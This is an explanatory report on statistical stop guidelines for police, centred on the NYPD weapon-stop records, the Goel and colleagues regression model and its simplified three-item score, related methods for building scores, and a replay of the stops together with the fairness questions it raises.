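# Statistical guidelines for police stop and search decisions, and whether they are fair

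## What is a police stop, and what is written down about it?

A police stop is a brief detention of a person on suspicion of a crime, short of an arrest. Officers choose whom to stop with little guidance, and many of the people they stop are carrying nothing illegal. Researchers have used records of past stops to estimate how likely each one was to find what the officer suspected. From these estimates they have made short scoring rules, called stop guidelines, that officers could use on the street to decide whether to stop someone.

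People disagree about whether such guidelines would be fair. Much of the evidence comes from New York City, where officers of the police department (the NYPD) have been supposed to fill in a form after each stop for more than twenty years.

### From a stop to an arrest

The American law of stops goes back to an encounter in Cleveland on 31 October 1963, which Gillman, Graber and Whittington describe in *Terry v. Ohio, 392 U.S. 1 (1968)*. A plainclothes detective, Martin McFadden, watched John Terry and another man take turns walking up to a store, looking in the window and coming back to confer. McFadden thought they were planning a robbery. He went over, said he was a police officer and asked for their names. Terry mumbled something, and McFadden grabbed him, patted the outside of his clothes and found a gun.

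McFadden had seen no crime, so he had no grounds for an arrest until he felt the gun. According to the opinion excerpted in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Terry v. Ohio (1968)*, the trial court admitted the gun as evidence because it considered an investigatory stop less than an arrest, and a frisk of the outer clothing for weapons less than a full search for evidence. The Supreme Court ruled for the police in 1968. By the National Constitution Center's summary, it held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures does not stop police from detaining someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, or from frisking that person if they reasonably believe the person is armed.

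"Reasonable suspicion" means that the officer can state specific facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect that a crime has happened, is happening or is about to happen. McFadden met this standard because he could describe the men pacing, looking in the window and conferring. A hunch is not enough, so an officer who only had a bad feeling about Terry could not have stopped him lawfully. Probable cause, which an officer needs for an arrest or a full search, is a higher standard. The law sets no percentage probability for reasonable suspicion, and whether a court could ever accept one is a separate legal question.

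Each further step needs its own grounds. Suppose a man matches a witness's description of a burglar. An officer may stop him on that basis, but needs some reason to think he is armed before frisking him (patting him down), and probable cause before searching his bag for stolen goods. In practice, officers have often frisked people almost automatically. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice*, studied 2.9 million stops that the NYPD recorded from 2008 to 2012. Officers frisked the person in 56% of these stops and searched in 9%. They made an arrest in 6% and issued a summons, roughly a ticket, in another 6%.

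Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* describes two milder kinds of encounter that New York also recognises. At Level 1, an officer asks for information and needs no suspicion of a crime. At Level 2, the officer has some basis for suspicion and may ask accusatory questions, but the person may still walk away. The officer may hold someone only at Level 3, which is the stop proper. An encounter legally counts as a stop if a reasonable person would not have felt free to leave, which is not always easy to judge, for example when two officers face someone on a dark street. From July 2024 to June 2025, the NYPD reported 2.7 million encounters, of which nearly 98% were Level 1 and about 1% were Level 3. The research on stop guidelines concerns Level 3.

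### Who decides, and on what

Terry set a minimum for stops. Officers still decide which of the people who meet it to stop, and whether a stop is worth making at all.

Some stops begin with a 911 call, in which the caller gives a place and perhaps a description. But nearly half of the NYPD's reported stops start solely from the officer's own observations, according to the *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* by Mylan Denerstein (2026), the lawyer who monitors the department for a federal court. In these stops, the officer may have only moments to decide, and nobody else has weighed the evidence. The cues can be slight, such as a bulge at the waistband, a change of direction or a "furtive movement", and they may have innocent explanations. The bulge may be a phone rather than a gun, and a man who turns around when he sees a patrol car may be tired of being stopped rather than hiding something.

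For over a decade, New York officers gave "furtive movement" as the reason for a stop more often than any other, as Dunn and Shames (2019) report in *Stop-and-Frisk in the de Blasio Era*. Its use fell sharply from 2014, and in 2017 the police department took it off the stop form. That year officers most often wrote that the person matched a specific suspect description (54% of stops) or was close to the scene of a crime (37%), both of which are easier for someone else to check than a furtive movement.

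A supervisor reviews the stop afterwards, but the review catches few unlawful stops. In the first half of 2025, Denerstein's auditors judged 11% of the stops they examined unlawful, while the supervisors who had reviewed the same stops judged only 1% unlawful.

### The form

In the years that researchers have studied most closely, officers recorded stops on a form called the UF-250. It had fields for the date, time and coordinates, and for whether the stop took place indoors or outdoors, in public housing or on public transit. The officer entered the person's sex, race, age, height, weight and build, how many minutes the officer watched before stepping in, whether the officer wore a uniform, and whether a radio call prompted the stop. The officer also entered the suspected crime, chosen from 113 categories, and ticked the reasons for the stop on two lists. The last fields recorded whether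 the officer frisked, searched or arrested the person, and whether the officer found a weapon or drugs.

Some reasons on the two lists, such as "suspicious bulge", "acting as a lookout" and "evasive response", concern what the person wore or did. Others, such as "high crime area" and "time of day", apply to everyone on the block.

A completed form can record very little about a stop, as an invented example shows. At 10.40 on a Friday night, outside a public housing building, a uniformed officer watches a 19-year-old man for one minute and stops him on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The officer frisks him and finds nothing. On the form, the officer ticks "furtive movements" and "high crime area" as the reasons for the stop. A researcher who opens the file years later has little more than these details and cannot tell which officer made the stop, because the public data leave out all information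 about officers.

Officers must be able to name the suspected crime before the stop, but they write it down afterward, along with the rest of the form, when they already know how the stop turned out. This is one of several ways errors can enter the records.

The most common suspected crime from 2008 to 2012 was criminal possession of a weapon, which accounted for 760,502 stops, about a quarter of the total. These stops matter a great deal to the research because they have an unusually clear test of success: whether the person had a weapon. An arrest is a less clear outcome because it depends partly on the officer's choices and may be unrelated to the original suspicion.

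### How many stops, and of whom

The New York Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, compiles the department's annual counts. The table draws on its *Stop-and-Frisk Data*, and each share is calculated from all stops recorded that year.

| Year | Recorded stops | Black | Latino | White | No arrest or summons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 685,724 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 88% |
| 2017 | 11,629 | 57% | 31% | 8% | 67% |
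| 2021 | 8,947 | 60% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| 2024 | 25,386 | 58% | 30% | 5% | 69% |

The NYPD's recorded stops fell by 98% between 2011 and 2017. Far fewer Black and Latino New Yorkers were stopped as a result, but the racial make-up of those stopped hardly changed. Black and Latino people make up roughly half of the city's population but were more than four fifths of those stopped in every year shown.

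Stops have since climbed again. Officers recorded 26,405 in 2025, up 4% from the year before, according to Red Hook Star-Revue's *A year of data reveals continuing racial disparities in NYPD encounters*. A police spokesperson quoted by Amsterdam News (2026) said there were under 30,000. In October 2026 Denerstein's office, the NYPD Monitor, estimated that officers had failed to properly report over 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18%, which would bring the true total to about 32,000.

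The NYPD Monitor (2026) audited three kinds of specialised street team and found that 91% of the people they stopped in 2025 were Black or Hispanic and 5% were white. These teams mostly make stops on their own initiative, so their figures may differ from those for the whole city.

### The Floyd ruling

In 2013 a federal judge decided *Floyd v. City of New York*, a class action by people whom the NYPD had stopped. The judge found that officers had stopped people without the justification the Fourth Amendment requires, and had done so in a racially discriminatory way, which violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The judge ordered reforms and appointed an independent monitor to oversee them. The department had to adopt body-worn cameras and begin tracking and investigating complaints of racial profiling.

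The case is still open. Denerstein wrote in February 2026 that twelve years of monitoring had not brought the NYPD into substantial compliance. By then the department had hired Sharad Goel, first author on *Precinct or Prejudice*, to advise it on racial disparities. Goel had helped develop the idea of a stop guideline from the department's records.

The latest audit, *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026), covers the last quarter of 2025. Denerstein rated 91% of reported stops lawful, along with 76% of frisks and 75% of searches. For stops that officers began on their own initiative, the figures were 83%, 63% and 57%. Of the lawful stops, 38% ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of the unlawful ones. This is probably some evidence that officers find more when they have better grounds for a stop, but only about three dozen of the 405 audited stops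 were unlawful. Part of the gap also comes from radio calls, which nearly always lead to lawful stops and often to arrests. Among stops that officers began themselves, 18% of the lawful ones and 8% of the unlawful ones ended in an arrest.

### Hit rates, thresholds and two kinds of inequality

The hit rate is the share of stops or searches in which the officer finds what they were looking for. According to Dunn and Shames, the hit rate for weapons when New York officers frisked people from 2014 to 2017 was 6% for Black and Latino people and 9% for white people.

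A threshold is the lowest estimated chance, or the lowest score, at which an officer makes a stop. If an officer would stop a man with a one in ten chance of carrying a gun but not a man with a one in a hundred chance, the officer's threshold is somewhere between the two. Hardly any officers think in such figures, so researchers infer the threshold from what officers do.

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often police stop or search them, whatever the cause. According to the Legal Defense Fund, Black New Yorkers were eleven times as likely as white New Yorkers to face a Level 3 stop in the year to June 2025, relative to their numbers in the city. We can't tell from this figure alone what caused the disparity.

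One possible cause is a double standard, in which officers apply a lower threshold for stopping members of one group than members of another in similar circumstances. For example, an officer might see two men on the same corner at the same hour, with the same bulge under the same sort of jacket, and stop the Black man but not the white man.

Disparities and double standards can each occur without the other. If commanders send ten times as many officers to a mostly Black neighbourhood, police will stop Black residents far more often, even if every officer in the city applies the same 5% threshold. This is a disparity without a double standard, though one may well object to the deployment. Conversely, suppose that Black pedestrians in some district give officers less ground for suspicion than white pedestrians do, but officers stop them on weaker evidence. The two groups' stop rates could then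 be equal despite the double standard.

Researchers would fit a stop guideline to records that years of such choices have produced. Goel and colleagues think these records can help correct past practice. The forms show which stops found a weapon, so one can identify the reasons that rarely led to one and tell officers to drop stops based on them. In New York those unproductive stops fell disproportionately on Black and Hispanic people, so dropping them should narrow the disparity too. Others worry that a rule fitted to these records may repeat the same choices, because the records cover only the people whom officers chose to stop, in the places where commanders chose to send them, with reasons that the officers themselves wrote down.

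## How is a stop guideline built from past records?

To build their guideline, Goel and colleagues first fitted a large statistical model to the NYPD's stop forms to estimate how likely each stop was to turn up a weapon. They then simplified the model into a rule that an officer could apply from memory on the street.

### Why only weapon stops

Out of 2.9 million stops, the researchers kept only the 760,502 made on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and counted a stop as a success if the officer found a weapon.

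Analyzing stops for different suspected crimes together would have made the results misleading. Suppose officers find drugs in 10% of drug stops and a weapon in 3% of weapon stops, whatever the person's race. If drug stops make up a larger share of stops for white people than for other people, white people's overall hit rate will be higher, and officers will seem to demand more evidence before stopping them. This could easily happen in New York, where drug stops succeed more often than weapon stops and involve relatively more white people.

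Arrests are a less clear outcome. Officers do not arrest everyone they find with a weapon, and a high arrest rate among white people could mean either that officers stop white people only on good evidence or that officers are too quick to arrest them.

Counting weapons has its own problems. Most of the weapons found were knives (77%), and only 12% were guns. Police may also make weapon stops for other purposes, such as showing their presence or gathering information about local crime, and a stop that finds no weapon may still serve those purposes. Goel and colleagues reply that the officer's stated reason was suspicion of a weapon, so it is fair to ask whether the person was likely to have one. They also got similar results when they used arrests as the outcome.

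### The full model

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Each fact about a stop has a number attached to it, called a coefficient. One adds up the coefficients of the facts that apply and converts the sum into a probability:

chance of a weapon = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

A sum of −3.5 gives a chance of about 3%, which is close to the overall hit rate for weapon stops. If another fact adds 1 to the sum, the chance rises to nearly 8%. A computer calculates the coefficients that make the estimated chances best fit the outcomes of past stops.

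Goel and colleagues used only facts that an officer could have known before the stop. They included nearly all the fields on the form, such as the person's race and the precinct, but left out the last fields, which record what the officer did and found.

They then added a term for every pair of these facts, because a fact may matter more in one setting than in another. For example, "suspicious object" has a coefficient of 0.36 by itself. The model adds another 0.38 if the person is male, and 0.44 if the stop is outside both public housing and transit. With all the pairs, the model has 7,705 terms.

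Many of the terms are hard to interpret individually. For example, one of the largest negative coefficients (−1.03) is for stops made in August in Precinct 114. Goel and colleagues warn against reading much into any one coefficient, and they did not report margins of error for them. The model is meant to predict well as a whole, and one can check its predictions without explaining each coefficient.

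One of the inputs needed a calculation of its own. The *local hit rate* is the share of weapon stops near a given place that found a weapon in the previous year, with closer stops counting for more:

local hit rate = Σ yᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/2)

Here yᵢ is 1 if stop *i* found a weapon and 0 if it did not, and dᵢ is its distance in kilometres. A stop on the same spot has a weight of 1, a stop one kilometre away 0.61, and a stop three kilometres away 0.01. Suppose the area had only three stops last year: one on this corner that found nothing, one a kilometre away that found a knife, and one two kilometres away (weight 0.14) that found nothing. The local hit rate is 0.61 / (1 + 0.61 + 0.14), or about 35%. In practice the average covers many more stops. The guideline uses the previous year's figures because an officer in March 2011 could not have known how stops would turn out later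 that year.

Goel and colleagues fitted the model on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010, using the 2008 stops to calculate the first local hit rates. They then tested it on 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. A model with thousands of terms can pick up chance patterns in the records it was fitted on, so doing well on those same records would be weak evidence that it works on new ones. Testing on later years is also closer to how a police department would use the model.

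### How good are the estimates?

The first measure reported is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen stop from the test years that found a weapon than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 50% and perfect sorting 100%. The full model scored 83%.

This is a good score given how little information the officer has. Risk scores for bail or parole usually draw on detailed files, including the person's criminal record, which an officer on patrol doesn't have. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Personalized Risk Assessments in the Criminal Justice System*, call it perhaps surprising that a statistical approach works in this setting.

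But the AUC only measures whether the stops are in the right order. Dividing every estimate by ten would leave the AUC at 83%, even though the estimates would be badly wrong. The estimates also need to be calibrated, which means that the predicted chances match what happens. For example, about 5% of the stops rated at 5% should find a weapon. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a model that gave every stop the same 3% would be well calibrated overall but wouldn't help in choosing between stops.

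To check calibration, Goel and colleagues grouped the test stops by estimated chance, to the nearest percent, and compared each group's estimate with its actual hit rate. The two were close over the whole range, and they were also close when the researchers split the stops by age, sex, race and precinct. Officers can only guess a stranger's age, height and weight, but typical errors of five years, two inches and ten pounds changed the estimates by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

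*WILDS* (2020), which introduces a collection of datasets for testing how well models perform when conditions change, also examines 506,283 of New York's weapon stops. It discusses them separately from the collection, as data where such changes did not make a model perform worse. In early experiments, however, the model did less well for Black pedestrians and for people stopped in the Bronx. This need not contradict the calibration results, because a model can be right on average about a group and still be poor at ranking its members by risk. It does suggest checking AUC as well as calibration separately for each group.

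Both measures describe only people whom officers actually stopped, and this limits how anyone can use the estimates.

### The two-part rule

The rule has one adjustable number, *p*, which is the threshold. An officer stops someone only if both of these are true:

1. The officer would have stopped the person anyway, under usual practice.
2. The estimated chance of finding a weapon is at least *p*.

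The guideline is meant to improve the officer's usual judgement, but it keeps that judgement as its first part because the model has learned only from people whom officers chose to stop. Suppose the model estimates a 12% chance of finding a weapon in stops for a "suspicious object" at some subway station. That figure comes from people who had already caught an officer's eye, perhaps partly because of something that the form does not record. Hundreds of other passengers may be carrying a toolbox or a long umbrella that one could call suspicious, but nobody has checked how many of them have a weapon. If officers stopped them all because of the 12% figure, they might find far fewer weapons than the model predicts.

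So officers can use the guideline to drop stops but not to add them, and it depends on officers continuing to pick people out roughly as they did before. Goel and colleagues expect a department would have to refit the model from time to time, because changes in officers' behaviour could make it less accurate.

The city or the police department chooses *p*. A higher *p* means fewer stops and fewer weapons found. Choosing *p* means deciding how many fruitless stops to accept for each stop that finds a weapon, up to 19 at 5% and up to 99 at 1%.

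### From 7,705 terms to three

No officer can add up thousands of terms before a stop. A handheld computer could, but Goel and colleagues thought police departments were unlikely to adopt a model whose workings nobody could follow. They therefore fitted a much smaller model to the same stops from 2009 and 2010.

The smaller model has 98 terms: the 18 specific reasons on the form (leaving out the two "other" boxes), the 77 precincts, and the three types of location, which are public housing, public transit and neither. It has no terms for pairs, and it leaves out race, age and everything else about the person. Goel and colleagues also required that no reason have a coefficient below zero, since a suspicious bulge, for instance, should not make a weapon less likely. Without this requirement, several reasons had negative coefficients, and the model performed only marginally better.

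When Goel and colleagues fitted this model, five of the 18 reasons ended up above zero.

| Reason on the form | Points after rounding | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 3 | 2.6 |
| Sights and sounds of crime | 1 | 0.8 |
| Suspicious bulge | 1 | 0.6 |
| Witness report | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ongoing investigation | 0 | 0.1 |

The other 13, including "furtive movements", came out at exactly zero. Among people whom officers stopped, a tick in that box did not make a weapon any more likely once the model had accounted for the other reasons and the area. Some people who move furtively may still have weapons.

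Two simplifications turn this model into a stop score. The first is to skip the conversion into a probability. A larger sum always means a larger chance, so an officer can compare the sum itself with a threshold and reach the same decision. The second is to round the coefficients of the reasons to whole numbers, which leaves three items with any points. The precinct and location terms stay unrounded:

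score = 3 × object + 1 × sights and sounds + 1 × bulge + precinct term + location term

Each item counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The stop goes ahead if the score is at least a citywide threshold *T*.

This still looks awkward to use, because the precinct and location terms are decimals. But officers usually patrol one area for a whole shift, so someone can do that part of the sum for them in advance. Moving the two terms to the other side gives each area its own threshold, *Tr*:

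Tr = T − precinct term − location term

The officer then adds up the points for the three items and checks whether they reach *Tr*.

For example, suppose *T* is 0 in two invented areas. In the first, the precinct and location terms add up to −2.5, so *Tr* is 0 − (−2.5) = 2.5. A suspicious object scores 3, so the stop can go ahead. A bulge together with sights and sounds of crime scores only 2, so a stop based on those two items alone cannot. In the second area, the terms add up to +0.3, so *Tr* is −0.3. A stop with none of the three items scores 0, which is above the threshold, so the officer's usual judgement is enough.

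In the earlier invented example, an officer stopped a 19-year-old outside a public housing building for "furtive movements" in a "high crime area". That stop scores 0, so under the guideline the officer would not have stopped him in the first area but could have in the second.

Rounding makes no difference in either area. The unrounded values are 2.6 for the object and 1.4 for the bulge and the sights and sounds together, so a threshold of 2.5 still falls between them. Rounding would matter in an area with a threshold of 2.8, where an object passes at 3 points but would fail at 2.6. Such cases seem to matter little overall, since the rounded score performed almost exactly as well as the 98-term model on the test stops. Finding half the weapons took 8% of the stops with the rounded score, slightly more than the 6% with the full model.

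### Area thresholds or one for the whole city

When Goel and colleagues set *T* to find half the weapons, many areas, particularly in lower Manhattan, had thresholds of zero. Thresholds were higher in high-crime precincts with mostly Black and Hispanic residents, where officers had made many stops that were unlikely to find anything. The guideline therefore requires more evidence in some neighbourhoods than in others, and this report later discusses whether that is fair.

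A city might want a single threshold instead, for legal or political reasons. Goel and colleagues tried this by leaving the precinct and location terms out of the model, which then performed considerably worse. Part of the problem is that, without the area terms, a stop can only score a whole number from 0 to 5, so the city has very few thresholds to choose from.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) rebuilds the citywide score and compares it with *rule lists*, which are short chains of if-then statements chosen by a computer search for the best possible list. One such list predicts a weapon if the reason for the stop is a suspicious object or if the stop is on public transit, and otherwise predicts none.

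With a citywide threshold of 1, officers would have to make over 30% of the stops to find about half of the weapons. With a threshold of 2 or more, they would find less than a quarter of the weapons. The rule lists fell between these two results, finding at least 40% of the weapons with well under 25% of the stops.

This is a weakness of the citywide score, but we can infer little from it about the version with area thresholds, which the comparison left out. Some of the rule lists also use location, which the citywide score excludes. The comparison covers only the 325,800 stops in which officers frisked or searched the person.

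### Select, regress and round

Goel and Shroff later worked with others on a general method for making such scores, called "select, regress and round" (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020, *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*). The designer first chooses the maximum number of features in the rule (*k*) and the maximum size of the points (*M*), then follows these steps.

1. **Select.** Start with no features and add one at a time, each time choosing the feature that most improves the fit, until there are *k*.
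2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression on those features, using a method called the *lasso*, which pulls coefficients towards zero so that the model relies less on accidents in the data.
3. **Round.** Rescale the coefficients so that the largest becomes *M*, then round each one to the nearest whole number.

The third step as a formula, where βⱼ is the coefficient of feature *j* and wⱼ its points, is:

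wⱼ = round(M × βⱼ / largest |β|)

With *M* = 3, the New York coefficient for "suspicious object" becomes 3. Sights and sounds of crime become 3 × 0.8 / 2.6 = 0.92, which rounds to 1, and a suspicious bulge becomes 0.69, which also rounds to 1. The two weakest reasons round to 0. Goel and colleagues got the same points by rounding the coefficients directly. With *M* = 1, every reason except the suspicious object would round to 0, so the choice of *M* can determine which reasons count.

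The New York score differs from the recipe in two ways. Its reasons were narrowed down by the ban on negative coefficients rather than chosen one at a time, and its area terms are not rounded to whole numbers.

Jung and colleagues tested the recipe on 21 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a tumour is malignant, whether a borrower is a good risk and whether a mushroom is poisonous. They repeatedly built each rule on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. Rules with at most five features and points from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 87%, about the same as ordinary logistic regression using all the features (20 on average). Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns, reached 92%.

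A gap of five points matters, and on some problems it was much larger. In one dataset, the task is to predict whether White can win a chess endgame with a king and rook against a king. All the models that only add up points did badly on it, presumably because the value of a square depends on where the other pieces are. A stop score has the same limitation. If a bulge meant a lot on a hot day and nothing in winter, a fixed number of points for a bulge could not reflect this.

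People without much training in statistics can carry out the recipe. Jung and colleagues compared it with SLIM, a method that searches directly for the best whole-number points, and both classified 86% of cases correctly on average. SLIM often needed a lot of computing, and after six hours it had not found a provably best answer for 14 of the 21 datasets.

People can also use their own judgement in the first step. When Jung and colleagues applied the method to decisions about releasing defendants before trial, the computer selected five features, including unstable housing, which may predict missed court dates but would count against poorer defendants. After talking to experts in a prosecutor's office, they used only age and past failures to appear in court. The resulting rule did about as well as a random forest with 64 features. A police department could similarly remove an item it considered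 unfair and check how much less accurate the guideline became.

### Why do short rules come so close?

Jung and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat the short rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise. If the full scores follow bell curves of equal width for the successes and the failures, then:

AUC of short rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) / √(1 + γ) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The important quantity is γ, the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the full scores within each group. With γ at 0.5, a full model's AUC of 90% would fall only to 85%. In the 21 datasets, γ averaged 0.22 for five-feature rules, which would lower an AUC of 90% to about 88%.

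Intuitively, sorting stops does not require exact scores, because if one stop scores far above another, a little noise in both will rarely change which is higher.

However, the formula does not explain why γ is small; Jung and colleagues had to measure γ from the data. Their full scores come from a lasso regression, which is also a sum of points. So the argument explains why a short sum can replace a long one, but not why a sum should do nearly as well as a more flexible method.

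In a noisy problem, cases with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. Two officers might fill in identical forms about two men with bulges under their jackets, one of whom had a knife and the other a phone. No model, however complicated, can tell these stops apart using only the forms. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that many different models do about equally well on such problems, and that some of them are likely to be simple.

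*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains one step of this argument. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts use simpler kinds of model. A larger fraction of these perform nearly as well as the best among them, which makes it easier to find a good model that is even simpler.

Recognising objects in photographs is different, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Photographs have much more structure for a complicated model to find, and complicated models have done far better on them than simple ones.

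The New York records seem to fit the noisy case. When Goel and colleagues replaced their logistic regression with a random forest, the AUC was again 83%. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) later used another model that combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 79%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it covers only people whom officers frisked. A short rule can come close to a long one partly because what the forms record limits how well even the long one can predict weapons, so these results don't mean that weapons are easy to predict.

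Rudin does not think every simple model is adequate. For instance, a straight line usually fits the effect of age poorly, because the risk of reoffending falls as people get older and then levels off. The New York score avoids this problem by using only items that are either present or absent.

### Newer ways of making a score

Much of the later work tries to improve on rounding. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, point out that using the lasso to get a very short rule shrinks the coefficients so much that the model loses accuracy, and that rounding then reduces accuracy further. In their example, coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest feature gets the same number of points as the third strongest.

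Rescaling the coefficients before rounding them, as Jung and colleagues do, avoids some of this. With *M* = 3, the same coefficients become 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, but many other scales are possible. FasterRisk tries about 20 of them and rounds one coefficient at a time, taking into account how it rounded the earlier ones. It also chooses features without the heavy shrinkage. On six datasets, it consistently had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM, which had been the leading method. RiskSLIM is a successor to SLIM that estimates probabilities.

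FasterRisk also produces a set of almost equally accurate scores, which may be more useful to a police department than a slightly higher AUC. If one score relies on an item that officers interpret very differently from one another, the department can choose a similarly accurate score without that item.

Other researchers have changed what the computer optimizes. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions a user must answer and searches for the points that give a high AUC. Its scores predicted better than the alternatives on three of four datasets. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds scores that can capture nonlinear effects. Across the paper's classification datasets, these scores needed 60% fewer rules on average than AutoScore, an established method based on regression.

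The change that bears most directly on police stops comes from Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*. They note that the AUC takes no account of the threshold a user will actually apply, and that it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Their method instead looks for points that maximise the *net benefit*:

net benefit = successes / N − (p / (1 − p)) × false alarms / N

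*N* is the number of stops that officers consider, a success is a stop that finds a weapon, and a false alarm is a stop that does not. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the weight of a false alarm relative to a success. At a threshold of 5%, it is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one success.

Suppose that officers consider 1,000 stops. Under rule A they would make 100 of them and find 15 weapons, and under rule B they would make 300 and find 22. With a 5% threshold, each fruitless stop offsets 1/19 of a weapon found, so rule A is worth 15 − 85/19, or about 10.5 weapons, and rule B about 7.4. With a 1% threshold, fruitless stops count for much less, and rule B is better by 19.2 to 14.1. A department would have to decide how bad it is to stop someone who has done nothing wrong before it could choose between the rules.

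On eight public datasets, Chi and Birbil found no significant difference between their scores and the other methods in either AUC or net benefit, though their scores were shorter than ordinary logistic regression models. Their main tests used thresholds from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. These steps would be too coarse for weapon stops, where the average chance of success is about 3% and most of the relevant thresholds are below 10%.

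## What would the New York guideline have changed?

Goel and colleagues tested their guideline on past stops. Their test set contained 288,158 weapon stops from 2011 and 2012, and the form for each stop recorded whether the officer had found a weapon. They used the full model, which they had fitted to earlier years, to estimate each stop's chance of success, and ranked the stops from the highest estimate to the lowest. They could then count how many weapons officers would have found by making only the top 10% or 50% of these stops.

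Suppose officers made ten stops and found two weapons, in the stops that the model ranks second and seventh. If they had made only the three stops ranked highest, they would have found one weapon, which is 50% of the weapons from 30% of the stops.

No officer used the guideline in 2011 or 2012, so the replay, unlike a field trial, assumes that everyone would have behaved the same way if officers had been using it.

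### How likely were the stops to succeed?

Overall, 3% of the weapon stops found a weapon, but the chances varied widely between stops. According to Goel and colleagues, 43% of the stops had less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon, and 19% had less than a 0.5% chance. Goel, Perelman and colleagues (2017) later added in *Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data* that about 80% had less than a 3% chance. Most stops were below the average because a small number had a much higher chance and raised it.

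The same article gives an example of a stop that the model rated at 3%. One evening in March 2010, officers in Harlem stopped Devin Almonor, a thin, unarmed 13-year-old, after a radio call. On the form, they gave "fits description" and "furtive movements" as the reasons.

The chances also differed by race.

| People stopped | Share of weapon stops | Hit rate | Share of the group's stops with under a 1% chance |
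|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 61% | 2.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 30% | 3.6% | 34% |
| White | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| Everyone | 100% | 3% | 43% |

Among the people officers stopped, white people were more than four times as likely as Black people to have a weapon. This doesn't prove a double standard, because officers stopped the two groups in different places. Officers found a weapon in fewer than 1% of weapon stops in some public housing, compared with more than 30% on public transit in some precincts. Whatever the cause, a rule that drops the stops least likely to find a weapon will drop a larger share of the stops of Black people than of white people.

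Weapon stops seem to have been unusually unproductive. Goel and colleagues also estimated the chance of finding drugs in stops for suspected drug crimes, and it was below 1% in only 12% of those stops.

One objection is that officers may have had good reasons for a stop that the form does not record. Goel and colleagues accept that this could make them overestimate the number of stops with poor prospects. Suppose the model gives each of 100 stops a 0.9% chance of finding a weapon, but in ten of them the officer saw something that raised the real chance to 9%, and the other 90 had no chance at all. Saying that all 100 had less than a 1% chance would then be wrong, but dropping them all would still lose only about one weapon. The objection therefore weakens claims about individual stops more than it weakens the replay. Goel and colleagues add that the NYPD designed the form to record what it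 considers important, and that officers must be able to state their reasons for a stop anyway.

The number of stops with a high estimated chance of finding a weapon depends partly on the model. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* estimated that chance for about 1.1 million stops of all kinds from the same two years, and only about 1% of them, roughly 11,000, were rated above 9%. That is fewer than one would expect from the replay, in which the best 17,300 weapon stops had an average hit rate of about 25%. The later model used only 33 facts about each stop, and a model that is worse at distinguishing between stops will give fewer of them a high estimate.

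### How many stops would find how many weapons?

With the full model, officers would have found half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops it ranked highest, and 90% by making the top 58%. With the short score and a separate threshold for each area, they would have needed 8% of the stops to find half of the weapons and, as Goel and colleagues report, 66% to find 90%.

The results do not depend much on the type of model. When Goel and colleagues used a random forest instead, the 10% of stops it ranked highest accounted for 57% of the weapons found, compared with 58% for the regression.

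The next table converts these percentages into numbers of stops. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from the full model's results and the overall hit rate of 3%.

| Stops, ranked by estimated chance | Number of stops | Weapons found | Stops per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6% | 17,300 | 4,300 | 4 |
| Next 52% | 149,800 | 3,500 | 43 |
| Last 42% | 121,000 | 900 | 140 |

The last row provides the strongest evidence for a guideline. Over two years, officers stopped about 121,000 people and found about 900 weapons. A department could have skipped these stops and still found nine tenths of all the weapons.

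The middle row presents a harder choice. A department that made only the top 6% of stops would spare another 150,000 people a stop but miss about 3,500 more weapons. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a stop does, how much harm the weapons would do, and whether stops deter people from carrying them. The replay measures none of these.

Even in the top 6% of stops, about 75% of people had no weapon. That is far better than the usual 97%, but the guideline would not have let officers pick out armed people with any confidence.

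### Would officers still find the guns?

Since most of the weapons were knives, a rule could find half of the weapons while missing most of the guns. Goel and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to predict which stops would find a gun, and repeated the replay. Guns were much rarer, and 95% of the weapon stops had less than a 1% chance of finding one. Officers would have found half of the guns by making the 12% of stops that this model ranked most likely to find one, and 83% of the guns by making the top half.

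If guns made up 12% of the weapons in 2011 and 2012, as they did over the five years from 2008, officers were making roughly 280 weapon stops for each gun they found. In the top 12% of stops, they would have made about 70 for each gun. That would be a large improvement, but about 69 of every 70 people stopped would still not have had a gun.

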